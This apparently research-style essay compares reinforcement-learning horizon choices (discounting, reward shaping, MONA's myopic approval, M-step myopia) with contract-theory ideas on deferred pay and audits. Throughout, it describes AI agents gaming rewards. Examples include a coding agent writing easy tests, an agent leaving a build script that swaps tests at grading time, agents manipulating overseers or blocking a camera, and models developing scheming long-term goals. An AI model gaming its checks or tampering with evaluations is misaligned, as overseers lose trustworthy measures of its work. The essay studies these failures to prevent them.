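The explanation is overfitting, or mistaking accidents of a small sample for real patterns. With γ at 0, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in predicting what happens next don't affect its choice. For any given set of rewards, only one policy can then be best, barring ties. As γ approaches 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies in these problems could be best, depending on where each action leads. A planner with little data therefore has many more ways to choose the wrong one.

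Amit and colleagues showed what a lower γ does in temporal-difference learning, a common family of methods that update the estimated value of one state using the estimate for the next. Suppose the task calls for a discount factor of γ<sub>e</sub> and the trainer uses a lower γ instead. This has exactly the same effect as keeping γ<sub>e</sub> and adding a penalty of

λV², where λ = (γ<sub>e</sub> − γ)/2γ,

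as long as the trainer also rescales the rewards and the learning rate. V is the estimated value of a state. Going from 0.99 to 0.9 gives a λ of 0.05. The penalty pulls large estimates towards zero, which helps when they are large only by accident. Researchers call such penalties regularization.

They also trained simulated robots on limited data and scored the final policies on total undiscounted reward. Lower values of γ often produced better policies even on that measure. A γ of around 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps of experience, and lower values generally worked better with less. The benefit varied widely between tasks.

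This argument for a short horizon gets weaker as data accumulates, because more data corrects a faulty model. The argument for MONA doesn't weaken in this way, because more experience can't correct a reward that favors easy tests. It also gives ordinary RL more opportunities to learn to exploit that reward.

### When γ is part of the goal

The discount factor γ is sometimes part of what the trainer wants, though a trainer who lowers it for convenience assumes it isn't. If a company values profit this year far more than profit in ten years, a low γ describes its goal correctly, and raising γ would train the agent for a different goal.

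Pitis derives a form of discounting from seven axioms about rational choice, and finds that the discount factor may depend on the state and the action. It may exceed 1 for a while, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. A constant γ is a special case that can't represent every set of preferences satisfying the axioms.

He also proves that a trainer can reach the same best policy with any γ from 0 up to, but not including, 1 by rewriting the reward as

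R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ E[U*(s′)].

U*(s, a) is the long-run utility of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and U*(s′) is the same quantity for the next state. When the discount factor γ is 0, the U*(s′) term disappears, so the immediate reward has to equal the action's entire long-run value, as ideal approval does under MONA.

The equivalence covers only the best policy. Among imperfect policies, the rewritten reward can rank a worse one above a better one. Since training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated task, the choice of γ can still affect the result.

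Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, object to discounting in tasks that never end, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre. In one example, an agent repeatedly chooses between going left for an immediate reward of 1 and going right for a reward of 2 after five steps. With five steps of discounting, going right is worth 2γ⁵, where γ is the discount factor, so it looks better only when γ is above about 0.87. But if both routes take equally long to return to the choice, going right always earns twice as much over time. A trainer who set γ to 0.8 to speed up learning would teach the agent to go left.

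Their broader objection is that discounting doesn't always identify a best policy. One policy may do better from some states and another from others, and a system too small to represent every possible policy may have to choose between them. If the trainer averages the discounted values over all states, weighted by how often the policy visits each one, γ no longer affects the ranking, and the policy with the highest average reward per step comes first. Naik and colleagues recommend maximizing average reward directly.

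Setting the discount factor γ very close to 1 would also work in theory, but most algorithms that learn discounted values become unstable at such settings. The coding agent's task has a clear end, so this objection doesn't apply to it directly, and the total reward for the episode is a natural objective.

If the discount factor γ is too low, it can stop an agent from finishing its task. In an example from *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), an agent has to walk from position 0 to position 5. The five steps cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while staying at position 0 and pushing against the wall costs 1 per step. Without discounting, walking costs 15, while the cost of staying grows without limit. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking costs about 11.4 and staying costs only 10, so the best policy is never to leave. At 0.95, the costs are about 13.1 and 20,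 so the agent walks to the goal.

### What a long horizon costs a trainer

A trainer can lengthen the horizon without compensating the policy for the delay, because a policy has no expenses to cover before its reward arrives. A larger reward wouldn't work as compensation anyway, since multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged.

Training with a long horizon requires more data. Suppose one of two actions earns an extra point 100 steps later, and the reward at each of those 100 steps has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The total has a standard deviation of 10, so the trainer has to try each action about 800 times before the expected difference is twice its standard error. If the extra point arrived immediately and the trainer ignored later rewards, eight tries of each would be enough. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Lowering γ to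 0.9 wouldn't solve it, because the extra point would then count for only 0.00003.

Lowering γ partway is also an unreliable defence against gaming. In the earlier example of the coding agent, thorough tests earned 0.005 more from the test grade, but easy tests earned 0.4 more from the later program score. Easy tests therefore earn more overall whenever 0.4γ exceeds 0.005, which is true for any γ above 0.0125, so even a γ of 0.1 would leave the hack in place.

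If the program's score came 100 steps later, a γ of 0.9 would remove the incentive to write easy tests, but 0.99 would not. At 0.9, though, the trainer would also discard almost all the credit for honest work that is rewarded 100 steps later. Discounting depends only on how far away a reward is, so it can't separate gaming from honest work.

### Moving the reward without changing the incentive

Credit assignment is easier when rewards come early, so trainers often add intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping, but these can encourage the wrong behaviour. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. If the trainer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction, one move forward and one back earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle can earn more by circling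 than by reaching the goal. In 1998, researchers saw the same thing when an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They had rewarded it for driving towards the goal but hadn't penalized it for driving away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The trainer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

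F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. On the bicycle, a move towards the goal might raise the potential by 3. A move away then costs 3, and going forward and back loses 2 points overall.

With γ at 1, the agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses it on leaving. Over an episode, all the potentials cancel except the first and last. If the last is 0, every policy's total changes by −Φ(start), so the policies' ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping can guarantee this without further knowledge of the task.

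The ideal potential is the most reward the agent could still earn from each state. As Klassen points out, the best achievable future reward is then zero from every state, which makes learning easy. The reward for each action already includes its later consequences.

Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA's approval as "a kind of reward shaping", but it differs importantly from potential-based shaping. Suppose a reviewer reads the coding agent's tests and forecasts that easy ones will be worth 0.3 and thorough ones 0.8. The trainer could use this forecast as a potential under ordinary RL or as approval under MONA. The table uses the invented scores from earlier, with γ = 1 for ordinary RL.

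| | Easy tests | Thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| Grade for the tests | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| Reviewer's forecast, added immediately | 0.300 | 0.800 |
| Later score for the program | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| Forecast subtracted at the later step | −0.300 | −0.800 |
| Credit for writing these tests, ordinary RL with shaping | 1.090 | 0.695 |
| Credit for writing these tests, MONA | 0.390 | 0.895 |

Both methods add the same forecast at the same moment. Potential-based shaping subtracts the forecast at the later step, leaving the program's actual score, so easy tests still earn the most reward. Because MONA omits both the subtraction and the score, thorough tests earn more than easy ones.

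Giving a reward earlier doesn't make it safer if it still reflects the corrupted score. If a reviewer correctly predicted the program's scores, 1.0 and 0.6, and used them as approval, the agent would learn the hack under MONA too.

A bank could pay a loan officer her bonus when she signs a loan and take money back if the borrower defaults. If she could always repay it, the bank could set the amounts to give her exactly the same incentive as a deferred bonus, and she wouldn't have to wait for her money. But she may have spent it, so a bank that can't recover the money has to hold the bonus until it knows whether the borrower defaults. A trainer can assign a negative reward at any step and so doesn't have this reason to delay a reward.

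### How much of the disagreement this explains

Because γ is a setting, AI researchers can propose a remedy that employers can't fully copy. A bank could pay a loan officer according to this month's reviews alone, but she would still think about promotion and her next job. (Whether a policy trained with a short horizon could still pursue longer-term aims of its own is a separate question.)

This doesn't explain why a trainer would want to ignore later rewards. Contract theory often recommends delay, while trainers who use MONA give up the later results, even though employers have to compensate people for waiting and trainers don't have to compensate a policy. From that difference alone, we might expect the two fields to give the opposite advice.

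The difficulty of credit assignment gives trainers a reason to prefer early rewards, but that reason applies whether or not the later results are trustworthy. Potential-based shaping can reduce the difficulty while keeping those results in the objective. If a coding agent is graded by hidden tests it can't influence, a trainer may have good reason to use a long horizon, even though training then needs more data.

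Choosing γ also gives the trainer no information about whether an agent can tamper with evidence that arrives later, and employers have the same problem.

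## Do trained policies respond to incentives as employees do?

When a bank announces a new bonus, a loan officer can change how she works the same day, because she can estimate what it will pay her before she receives anything. A policy in training changes only after it has acted and the trainer has scored the action. Contract theory studies payments that an agent anticipates, whereas a reward in training reinforces behavior by altering the agent itself.

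A trained policy can still behave as an employee would. If training finds the highest-scoring policy, that policy acts as if it had understood the reward from the start. But training often stops well short of this, and then results from contract theory may not carry over.

### Payment and reinforcement

*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin et al., 2026) sets out the usual conditions on a contract. The agent must expect to do at least as well by accepting as by refusing. The action the principal wants must be the one the agent thinks is best for itself, and the principal can't make the agent pay.

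An agent judges an offer by its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Yılmaz and colleagues simulated 20 small random problems in which the agent misjudged how its actions would turn out. The principal had to promise more than it would have promised a well-informed agent, but it paid less in the end because the agent overestimated what it would collect.

A policy can't turn down its reward function, so the trainer doesn't have to leave it better off and can use negative rewards freely. The policy's expectations about reward don't enter the training rule either. Its existing habits matter a great deal, though. Developers often penalize a language model for drifting too far from its original version. With that penalty, the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

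p<sub>old</sub>(y) × e<sup>r(y)/β</sup>,

where p<sub>old</sub> is the original probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. An employee offered $1 or $2 for the same effort would give the neutral answer every time. With β at 1, rewards of 1 and 2 raise the model's share of neutral answers only to 23%. Exaggerating the rewards to 0 and 3 raises it to 69%. If the original model never gave a certain response, no finite reward could make this formula produce it, whereas an employee can do something for the first time because of an offer of pay.

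| | Employee | Policy in training |
|---|---|---|
| When a reward changes behaviour | As soon as she expects it | After the policy has acted and training has adjusted it |
| Freedom to refuse | She can quit | None |
| Beliefs about the reward | They determine her choice | They don't enter the training rule |
| Later jobs or episodes | Her reputation follows her | They count only if training links them |

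### Reward as an incomplete contract

The strongest case for applying contract theory to trained policies is that trainers, like employers, struggle to specify what they want. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function to an incomplete contract. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of the facts. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, so they consider flawed rewards routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, a 2025 paper that applies the idea to language models, adds that human values are especially hard to translate into a reward.

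Incomplete contracts between people work because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a worker earns a fixed sum for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. She walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. If she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job, get a bad reputation or feel guilty. Some of these penalties would arrive long after she had been paid for the boxes, so even a contract with immediate pay relies on her looking further ahead. A robot trained in an empty room with the same reward would ignore the vase. Its trainer would have to add any such penalty deliberately.

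Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also argue that a designer can give an AI system only the stated reward, so there is a conflict of interest wherever that reward differs from what people want. This is their reply to the objection that employees have their own aims but an AI system gets its goal from its designer, so it shouldn't need incentives. They call a system weakly strategic if it does well on the flawed reward at people's expense, and strongly strategic if it might also manipulate people or rewrite its own reward. Reinforcement alone can produce weakly strategic behaviour, so contract theory's warnings about gaming don't require a policy to have motives.

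One of their suggestions favours a longer horizon. When a contract can't cover everything, the simplest solution may be to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears the consequences of every decision. The AI equivalent might be to reward a photo-tagging system for the social network's growth, advertising revenue and press coverage as well as for its tags. Offensive tags would hurt all of these. But a more capable system might find other ways to influence these measures, and under MONA the observed results could not count towards the reward for the tags.

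### When the evaluator sees only some of the work

Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that an agent with several tasks shifts effort towards those the principal can measure. Teachers paid according to their students' test scores may spend more time on test preparation and less on teaching creative problem-solving. A fixed salary can therefore be better than a bonus. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that trainers of self-driving cars may likewise need to weaken the reward for speed, since they can't measure consideration for other drivers as reliably.

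Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn this model into a theorem about AI. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work, only some of which the evaluator measures. It behaves as if it gave each quality the weight

λ × (weight in the reward) + (1 − λ) × (true importance).

An unmeasured quality has a reward weight of zero. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the principal's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. By the theorem, the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities.

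As a hypothetical example, suppose a program's correctness and readability matter equally, each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluator scores only correctness. The principal would want effort split equally between them. If each quality's true importance is 1 and the reward weight on correctness is also 1, an agent with λ at 0.5 spends 80% of its effort on correctness, and one with λ at 0.9 spends 99%.

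The assumption of a fixed budget is reasonable for an answer of limited length, though careful reasoning can improve several qualities at once. Wang and Huang accept that this reduces the distortion. They also claim only that a policy's choices look as though it were maximizing something, not that it literally is. Economists have a standard test for whether choices are consistent enough to fit that description, but Wang and Huang did not run it or any other experiment.

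How much a single overall score leaves uncontrolled depends on which qualities affect it. In their own model, a single score that weighted every quality by its true importance would cause no distortion. They therefore go too far when they argue that a single score must leave nearly everything uncontrolled because it is only one number.

Their method for predicting distortion has a similar problem. It divides the agent's weight on a quality by the quality's true importance, and predicts too much effort on any measured quality whose ratio exceeds 1. But effort depends on how the weights compare with each other. Take three equally important qualities with reward weights of 2, 10 and 0, and λ at 0.5. The ratios are 1.5, 5.5 and 0.5, so the method predicts too much effort on the first quality. With the square-root rule, that quality gets about 7% of the effort instead of the one-third it should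 get.

Wang and Huang also argue that gaming gets worse as agents acquire more tools, because evaluators have to check how each tool works with every other. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 100 tools form 4,950, so if the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of tools, the checks cover a shrinking share of the pairs. Their argument assumes that each pair needs its own check. A test of the finished product can exercise many pairs at once, as SpecBench's hidden tests do, though it may still miss some failures. Wang and Huang propose giving the same model different numbers of tools to see whether its unmeasured qualities decline as the number rises.

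Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't show whether a trainer should use a long or a short horizon. It covers a single period, so it has no delayed consequences. It also treats the evaluation as fixed, while the coding agent in the MONA experiments changed its own evaluation by writing easy tests. Wang and Huang only conjecture that agents above some level of capability benefit from weakening their evaluators. If such a threshold exists, it must depend heavily on the task, since a 2024 model was already capable enough to do this in the coding experiment.

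### Penalties and audits

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adapts the economics of crime to training without assuming that a model thinks about rewards. It defines an agent as having an incentive towards a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely.

In one study, two models are trained together. A solver writes a program or declines to answer, and an auditor either writes a test meant to expose a bug or lets the program pass. In the study's theory, the solver gains Ω from a plausible wrong answer, and G is its reward for a good answer minus its reward for a bad one that the auditor exposes. A good answer earns the solver more reward when the chance of an audit times G exceeds Ω. Becker and Stigler's official faces the same calculation when he considers a bribe.

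But the auditor learns too. As the solver improves, the auditor finds fewer mistakes and has less reason to look for them. The two incentives balance when

audit rate = Ω/G

good-answer rate = (C − K)/(C + F),

where the auditor earns C for catching an error, pays K for each audit and loses F for a false alarm. Suppose Ω is 1, G is 4, C is 2, K is 0.2 and F is 0.25 (made-up values). The auditor then checks 25% of answers, and 80% of answers are good. Doubling G halves the audit rate to 12.5% but leaves the share of good answers at 80%. A harsher penalty for the solver saves on auditing without improving the work.

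Training doesn't reliably settle at this balance, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training to try to keep the models near a state with good answers and few audits. A solver that had fully adapted to the low audit rate would not stay there, because it could give bad answers with little risk of an audit. But policies adapt gradually, whereas an employee who learned that audits had stopped could start cutting corners the next day.

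Agarwal and colleagues tested this on a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with a program that chose among eight sets of rewards. On problems held out from training, the share of responses that were wrong programs fell from 62% to 29%. The best of the main comparison methods ended at 60%, so the new method produced 52% fewer of what they call hallucinations. Each method in the comparison had only one training run. Declining to answer also lowers this figure, so part of the gain may reflect caution instead of better programming.

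On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of coding problems, the trained model gave wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% for a model trained with fixed rewards. But it declined so often that it solved fewer problems. It also scored below the original model on the researchers' measure of what the principal wants. The researchers attribute this to a change in difficulty, since the model had learned when to decline on one set of problems and did the same on the new set, where it worked badly. An employee who knew how her employer valued each outcome could have worked out when to attempt the harder problems.

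### Does a short horizon in training make a policy short-sighted?

If training instils habits, those habits could include pursuing long-term goals. Richard Ngo raised this problem in his 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*, which Farquhar and colleagues cite for the risk that a model learns to optimize for itself.

Ngo also argues that approval has drawbacks and is not inherently safer than reward. Suppose an agent sends an email. Under ordinary RL, the trainer can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, but an overseer who gives approval can't. If she judges the email by predicting its results, she is doing in her head the same calculation that ordinary RL does. An overseer who approves whatever will lead to more berries could teach an agent to seek power for the sake of berries, just as a reward for each berry could.

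Defenders of myopic training reply that people make less dangerous mistakes when they approve actions than when they design rewards. An overseer who wants berries would still object if she saw the agent trying to take over the world to get them. Ngo doubts that this helps when the overseer doesn't understand the agent's plan. Much of the disagreement is about whether people can judge an unfamiliar action by anything other than its expected results.

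The two sides agree that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking. Suppose a policy is trained under MONA to carry out a two-month research project, with an overseer who approves each step that seems likely to help. The policy might learn which steps win approval, or it might acquire the goal of completing the project and choose its steps accordingly. If both versions take the same steps, they earn the same rewards, so training does not favour either. They would behave differently only where a step that helped the project would lose approval, or where nobody was scoring the steps.

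Farquhar and colleagues concede that this could happen if developers succeed in giving a model a "character". Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode, even if the episodes are short. By that reasoning, the far-sighted approval that makes MONA useful could also encourage far-sighted goals.

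MONA's theorem about incentives doesn't rule this out, because it describes the training objective. Farquhar and colleagues explain the theorem by saying that the agent won't "choose" a hack because it does not "care" about later returns. The quotation marks are theirs, and they are needed because the proof doesn't show anything about a policy's motives. The conclusion is sound in Agarwal and colleagues' sense of "incentive", because later rewards don't make an earlier action more probable.

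The MONA experiments tested policies on the kinds of task they had trained on, so they show mainly what training reinforced. To find out what a policy optimizes for, researchers could give it an unfamiliar task in which a first step with an immediate loss leads to a large gain later, and compare its behavior with that of a policy trained with ordinary RL from the same starting model.

### When training links separate episodes

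A trainer can also lengthen the horizon by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a news recommender scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. The recommender could score better by changing users' interests, or by driving away users who are hard to predict. The paper calls an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if the learning method would teach that behaviour given enough training, and "pursued" if the system does it. A short-sighted method can hide an incentive that is present, but a change to the training procedure can reveal it.

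In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. As a made-up example, cooperating might lower the current reward by 1 and raise the next round's by 3. An agent that always cooperates would then get 2 a round after the first, and one that never does would get 0. But the discount factor is set to 0, so only the present reward should count and the agent should never cooperate.

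Ordinary short-sighted learners behaved as intended. But population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, often produced cooperation. A learner that happens to cooperate benefits later, and the procedure then copies it. Each learner still optimizes over one step, but the copying favors learners that do well over many. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also sometimes produced cooperation, possibly because the agent couldn't tell whether a good reward came from cooperating now or from having cooperated a moment earlier.

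Krueger and colleagues fixed both failures by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each left before it could benefit from its investment. Germany rotates officials on the same principle. The fix did not work well in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where population-based training had made users' interests change sooner and by more.

The same thing could happen under MONA. Suppose that in one training run in 100, the model learns by accident to write easy tests, and that these models get the highest program scores. A developer who trains 50 models and keeps the highest-scoring one has about a 40% chance of keeping one with the hack. Within each run, later rewards never counted towards earlier actions, but the developer has still selected for the hack that MONA was meant to prevent.

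## How can delayed evidence be used without inviting tampering?

The developer who kept the highest-scoring of 50 training runs could have checked that run for a hack using tests that no agent had touched. To use late evidence safely, a principal has to limit how the agent can affect it before it arrives. The simplest way is to measure after the agent has gone.

### Paying a CEO after she retires

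*Dynamic CEO Compensation* (Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues, 2012) models a CEO who retires after L years. If she can't manipulate results, her income after retirement shouldn't depend on the firm's performance, since that would expose her to risk for no benefit. But suppose she can raise this year's return by lowering a later one, for example by delaying an expense. If she can postpone the damage by up to M years, some of the harm from her last year at work may not appear until year L + M. The firm should therefore keep her pay in an account that she can draw on gradually but can't empty before then.

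In the paper's numerical example, the CEO works for three years, draws income for five and doesn't discount the future. Any damage from manipulating returns appears one year later. An extra percentage point of return in year 3 raises her pay by about a third of a percent in each of years 3, 4 and 5, or 1% of a year's pay in total. Suppose she can add 0.8 points to year 3 by taking one point from year 4. If her pay ignored year 4, she would gain 0.8% of a year's pay. Under the contract, the point lost in year 4 lowers her pay by 0.4% in each of years 4 and 5, which cancels the gain.

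The account holds shares and cash, and the CEO can sell shares without withdrawing the money. Suppose 60% of the account's value must be in shares, and it starts with $6 million in shares and $4 million in cash. If the share price doubles, she can sell $2.4 million of shares to reduce her risk, but the proceeds stay in the account in case the rise was artificial. Edmans and colleagues warn that letting awards vest sooner after high returns may tempt a CEO to inflate the price and cash out. They also prefer gradual vesting to clawback because the account withholds money automatically, while clawback requires a board decision.

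Marinovic and Varas concluded that firms should tolerate some manipulation near a CEO's departure because paying her to bear risk after she leaves is expensive. Edmans and colleagues judge that cost to be small, since the damage from manipulation grows with the size of the firm, while the cost of preventing it grows with the CEO's pay. At a $10 billion firm, manipulation that destroys 1% of the firm's value costs $100 million, ten times a $10 million pay package. Their argument is strongest for large firms, and they don't formally prove that preventing all manipulation is best.

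They knew of no large-scale study of vesting after departure, but gave an anecdotal example. The severance agreement of Stanley O'Neal, a former head of Merrill Lynch, let his unvested shares keep vesting on their original schedule.

The method depends on manipulation eventually reversing, so that any return a CEO moves forward from year 4 is missing in year 4. The firm has to know roughly how long she can hide the damage, and she must not be able to keep hiding it after she leaves, for instance through a loyal successor.

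An AI agent can still influence a measurement after it finishes the task. The agent that tried to cheat on the Kubernetes task left a build script that would replace the tests when the grader ran, after the agent had stopped working. Waiting a year to grade the work won't make easy tests harder. The grader therefore has to replace or isolate anything the agent left behind that could change the score.

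### Giving the record to someone else

If the agent has to stay, the principal can have someone else keep the record, as the New England bank did by having risk managers follow the loans. In the earlier bonus example, cutting the yearly tampering rate from 0.25 to 0.04 lowered the cost of the cheapest bonus from 4.00c to 2.02c, where c is the agent's cost of effort. If a record keeper would reduce tampering that much, the principal should be willing to pay up to 1.98c to hire one.

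But the agent might bribe the keeper. An agent about to lose a $10,000 bonus would pay almost that much for the keeper to erase a failure. By Becker and Stigler's reasoning, a keeper with a 5% chance of being caught will refuse a $10,000 bribe only if losing the job would cost him more than $200,000. If the principal raises the chance of detection to 50%, the loss only has to exceed $20,000. The principal could also give copies to two keepers. If each independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, there is only a 1% chance that both are. But if they report to the same manager, one bribe may be enough to corrupt both. Rotating keepers, as Germany does with officials, makes a corrupt bargain harder to sustain.

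Someone must also check whoever supervises the keepers. The principal can avoid an endless chain of supervisors by checking a random sample of records against the original evidence herself. Neither the agent nor the keepers should know in advance which records she will choose.

AI overseers need checking too. Heath points out in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that replacing exact approval with a trained model does not solve the oversight problem, because the model learns from limited data and may have flaws that an agent can exploit.

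An agent can still influence a separately owned judge if the judge relies on it for information. In the loan experiment, the agent couldn't alter the frozen model that made the decisions, but it could influence that model through the tone of its summaries. A judge needs evidence that was neither written nor selected by the agent, just as the simulator in the shopping experiments had to ignore the chatbot's claims.

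### Looking a few steps ahead

A trainer can also choose an optimization horizon between MONA's single step and the whole episode. Farquhar and colleagues call this M-step myopia. For an action at step i, the agent maximizes

E[r<sup>I</sup><sub>i</sub> + γ r<sup>I</sup><sub>i+1</sub> + … + γ<sup>M</sup> r<sup>I</sup><sub>i+M</sub> + r<sup>A</sup><sub>i+M+1</sub>].

The task's rewards, r<sup>I</sup>, count for the current step and the next M steps, and the overseer's approval, r<sup>A</sup>, comes at the end of that window. When M is 0, only one task reward counts, which is essentially MONA. Extending the window to the end of the episode gives ordinary RL.

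This hard cutoff differs from a low discount factor, which gradually reduces the weight of later rewards but never to zero, so a large enough reward can overcome any positive discount factor. Suppose honest work earns 1 after five steps, while a hack earns 4 after ten. With γ at 0.8, the honest reward is worth 0.33 and the hack 0.43, so training favours the hack. If the trainer sets γ to 1 and ignores rewards more than six steps away, the honest reward counts in full and the hack's reward can't count directly, however large it is.

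Later rewards can still influence an action indirectly. If the agent looks one step ahead, the credit for its first action depends on what it does at step 2. The agent is trained to choose that second action partly for its reward at step 3, so the step 3 reward also affects the credit for the first action. Farquhar and colleagues say this effect is hard to predict but probably less harmful than optimizing for the later reward directly.

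A longer window also gives the agent more reason to influence the overseer. With M at 5, the overseer's approval six steps from now counts towards today's action, so the agent can benefit from preparing her to approve. MONA's theorem rules out this incentive only for a one-step horizon. Within a longer window, both the rewards and the overseer's evidence have to be hard to corrupt.

Farquhar and colleagues tested horizons from one move to the full 50 in Camera Dropbox, the puzzle in which the agent can block a camera. They defined the horizon as the number of rewards in the window, so MONA had a horizon of 1. They also added approval at every move instead of only at the end. With accurate approval, a horizon of 1 was enough for good behaviour. With noisier approval, the agent failed at short horizons, behaved as intended at somewhat longer ones and hacked at even longer ones.

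An agent with no approval avoided hacking better than one with very noisy approval. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as large as the reward for putting a box in the hole. So an overseer whose judgements are mostly noise can be worse for safety than no overseer.

The safe range of horizons also depends on how long the hack takes. In another version of the puzzle, the agent needed one, two or three partly transparent boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. On larger boards, both the intended behaviour and the hack required longer horizons. A trainer who doesn't know the shortest possible hack has to guess cautiously. The coding agent that writes its own tests has no intermediate horizon, because its task has only two steps and the hack needs both.

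A trainer also cannot assume that each extra step of foresight improves performance. The invented rewards below have the same totals as Farquhar and colleagues' counterexample, where looking two steps ahead does worse than looking one.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

Looking one step ahead, the agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the upper path. Looking two steps ahead, it compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path. With a horizon of three steps, it takes the upper path again. Testing a few horizons therefore doesn't show how the agent will behave at the ones in between.

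### Checking the overseer against later results

Late outcomes can help a trainer even if they never count towards an agent's reward. The overseer records a forecast when she approves an action, and the trainer later compares it with what happened. If the overseer has rated a certain kind of plan too highly, she can give similar plans lower ratings in future, without changing the reward for past actions.

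This may only delay the problem, because outcomes still shape the agent if they shape the overseer who trains it. An extension of the coding example shows when this happens. The reviewer's forecasts again start at 0.3 for easy tests and 0.8 for thorough ones, but after each round she moves them 10% of the way towards the programs' actual scores, which are 1.0 with easy tests and 0.6 with thorough ones. The credit below also includes the small grade for the tests.

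| Corrections to the overseer | MONA's credit for easy tests | MONA's credit for thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.390 | 0.895 |
| 4 | 0.631 | 0.826 |
| 8 | 0.789 | 0.781 |
| 20 | 1.005 | 0.719 |
| Eventually | 1.090 | 0.695 |

After eight corrections, MONA favours the hack, and the final values are the ones ordinary RL would have used from the start. Suppose the reviewer instead learned from hidden tests, on which the programs scored 0.2 after easy tests and 0.7 after thorough ones. MONA would then still favour thorough tests.

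The same thing can happen over longer tasks. Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA with an expert's approval as one step of improvement over the expert, whereas imitating the expert is zero steps. If the trainer then bases approval on how well the improved agent would do, trains again, and keeps repeating this, the procedure is policy iteration. With exact approval, the policy after ten rounds gets at least as much reward as one that plans ten steps ahead and then lets the original expert take over. So even though each round is myopic, ten rounds can produce a ten-step hack if the task rewards it.

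Selecting overseers by their agents' results creates similar pressure. A trainer might apply the copying procedure that Krueger and colleagues studied to overseers, replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth in each round. If 1% of the overseers initially approve the first step of a hack, and their agents always score highest, their share doubles each round to 32% after five rounds, and they become a majority after six.

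The trainer can limit this pressure by using later evidence to reject bad overseers without ranking the rest. Suppose 10% of candidate overseers would teach a hack, and an audit catches 90% of them without rejecting any good ones. Only about 1.1% of the overseers that pass would teach the hack. Then picking the overseer whose agents score highest could undo much of this benefit, because it may well be one of the bad ones that passed.

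Rejecting or correcting an overseer also assumes that the trainer can recognize a failure. Farquhar and colleagues say that to fix a reward after something goes wrong, someone has to notice the bad behaviour, know how to correct the reward without spoiling the agent, and be able to replace the agent, all before the agent causes serious harm. They expect these conditions to hold for most current systems but not necessarily for more capable ones.

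Even a reliable audit can lose its value if developers keep revising the overseer until it passes, because each revision removes failures the audit can detect and leaves those it can't. Developers can guard against this by keeping a second set of tests that they don't use for training, revising the overseer or choosing a model. Once they use its results to make another revision, they need a new set for the next independent check.
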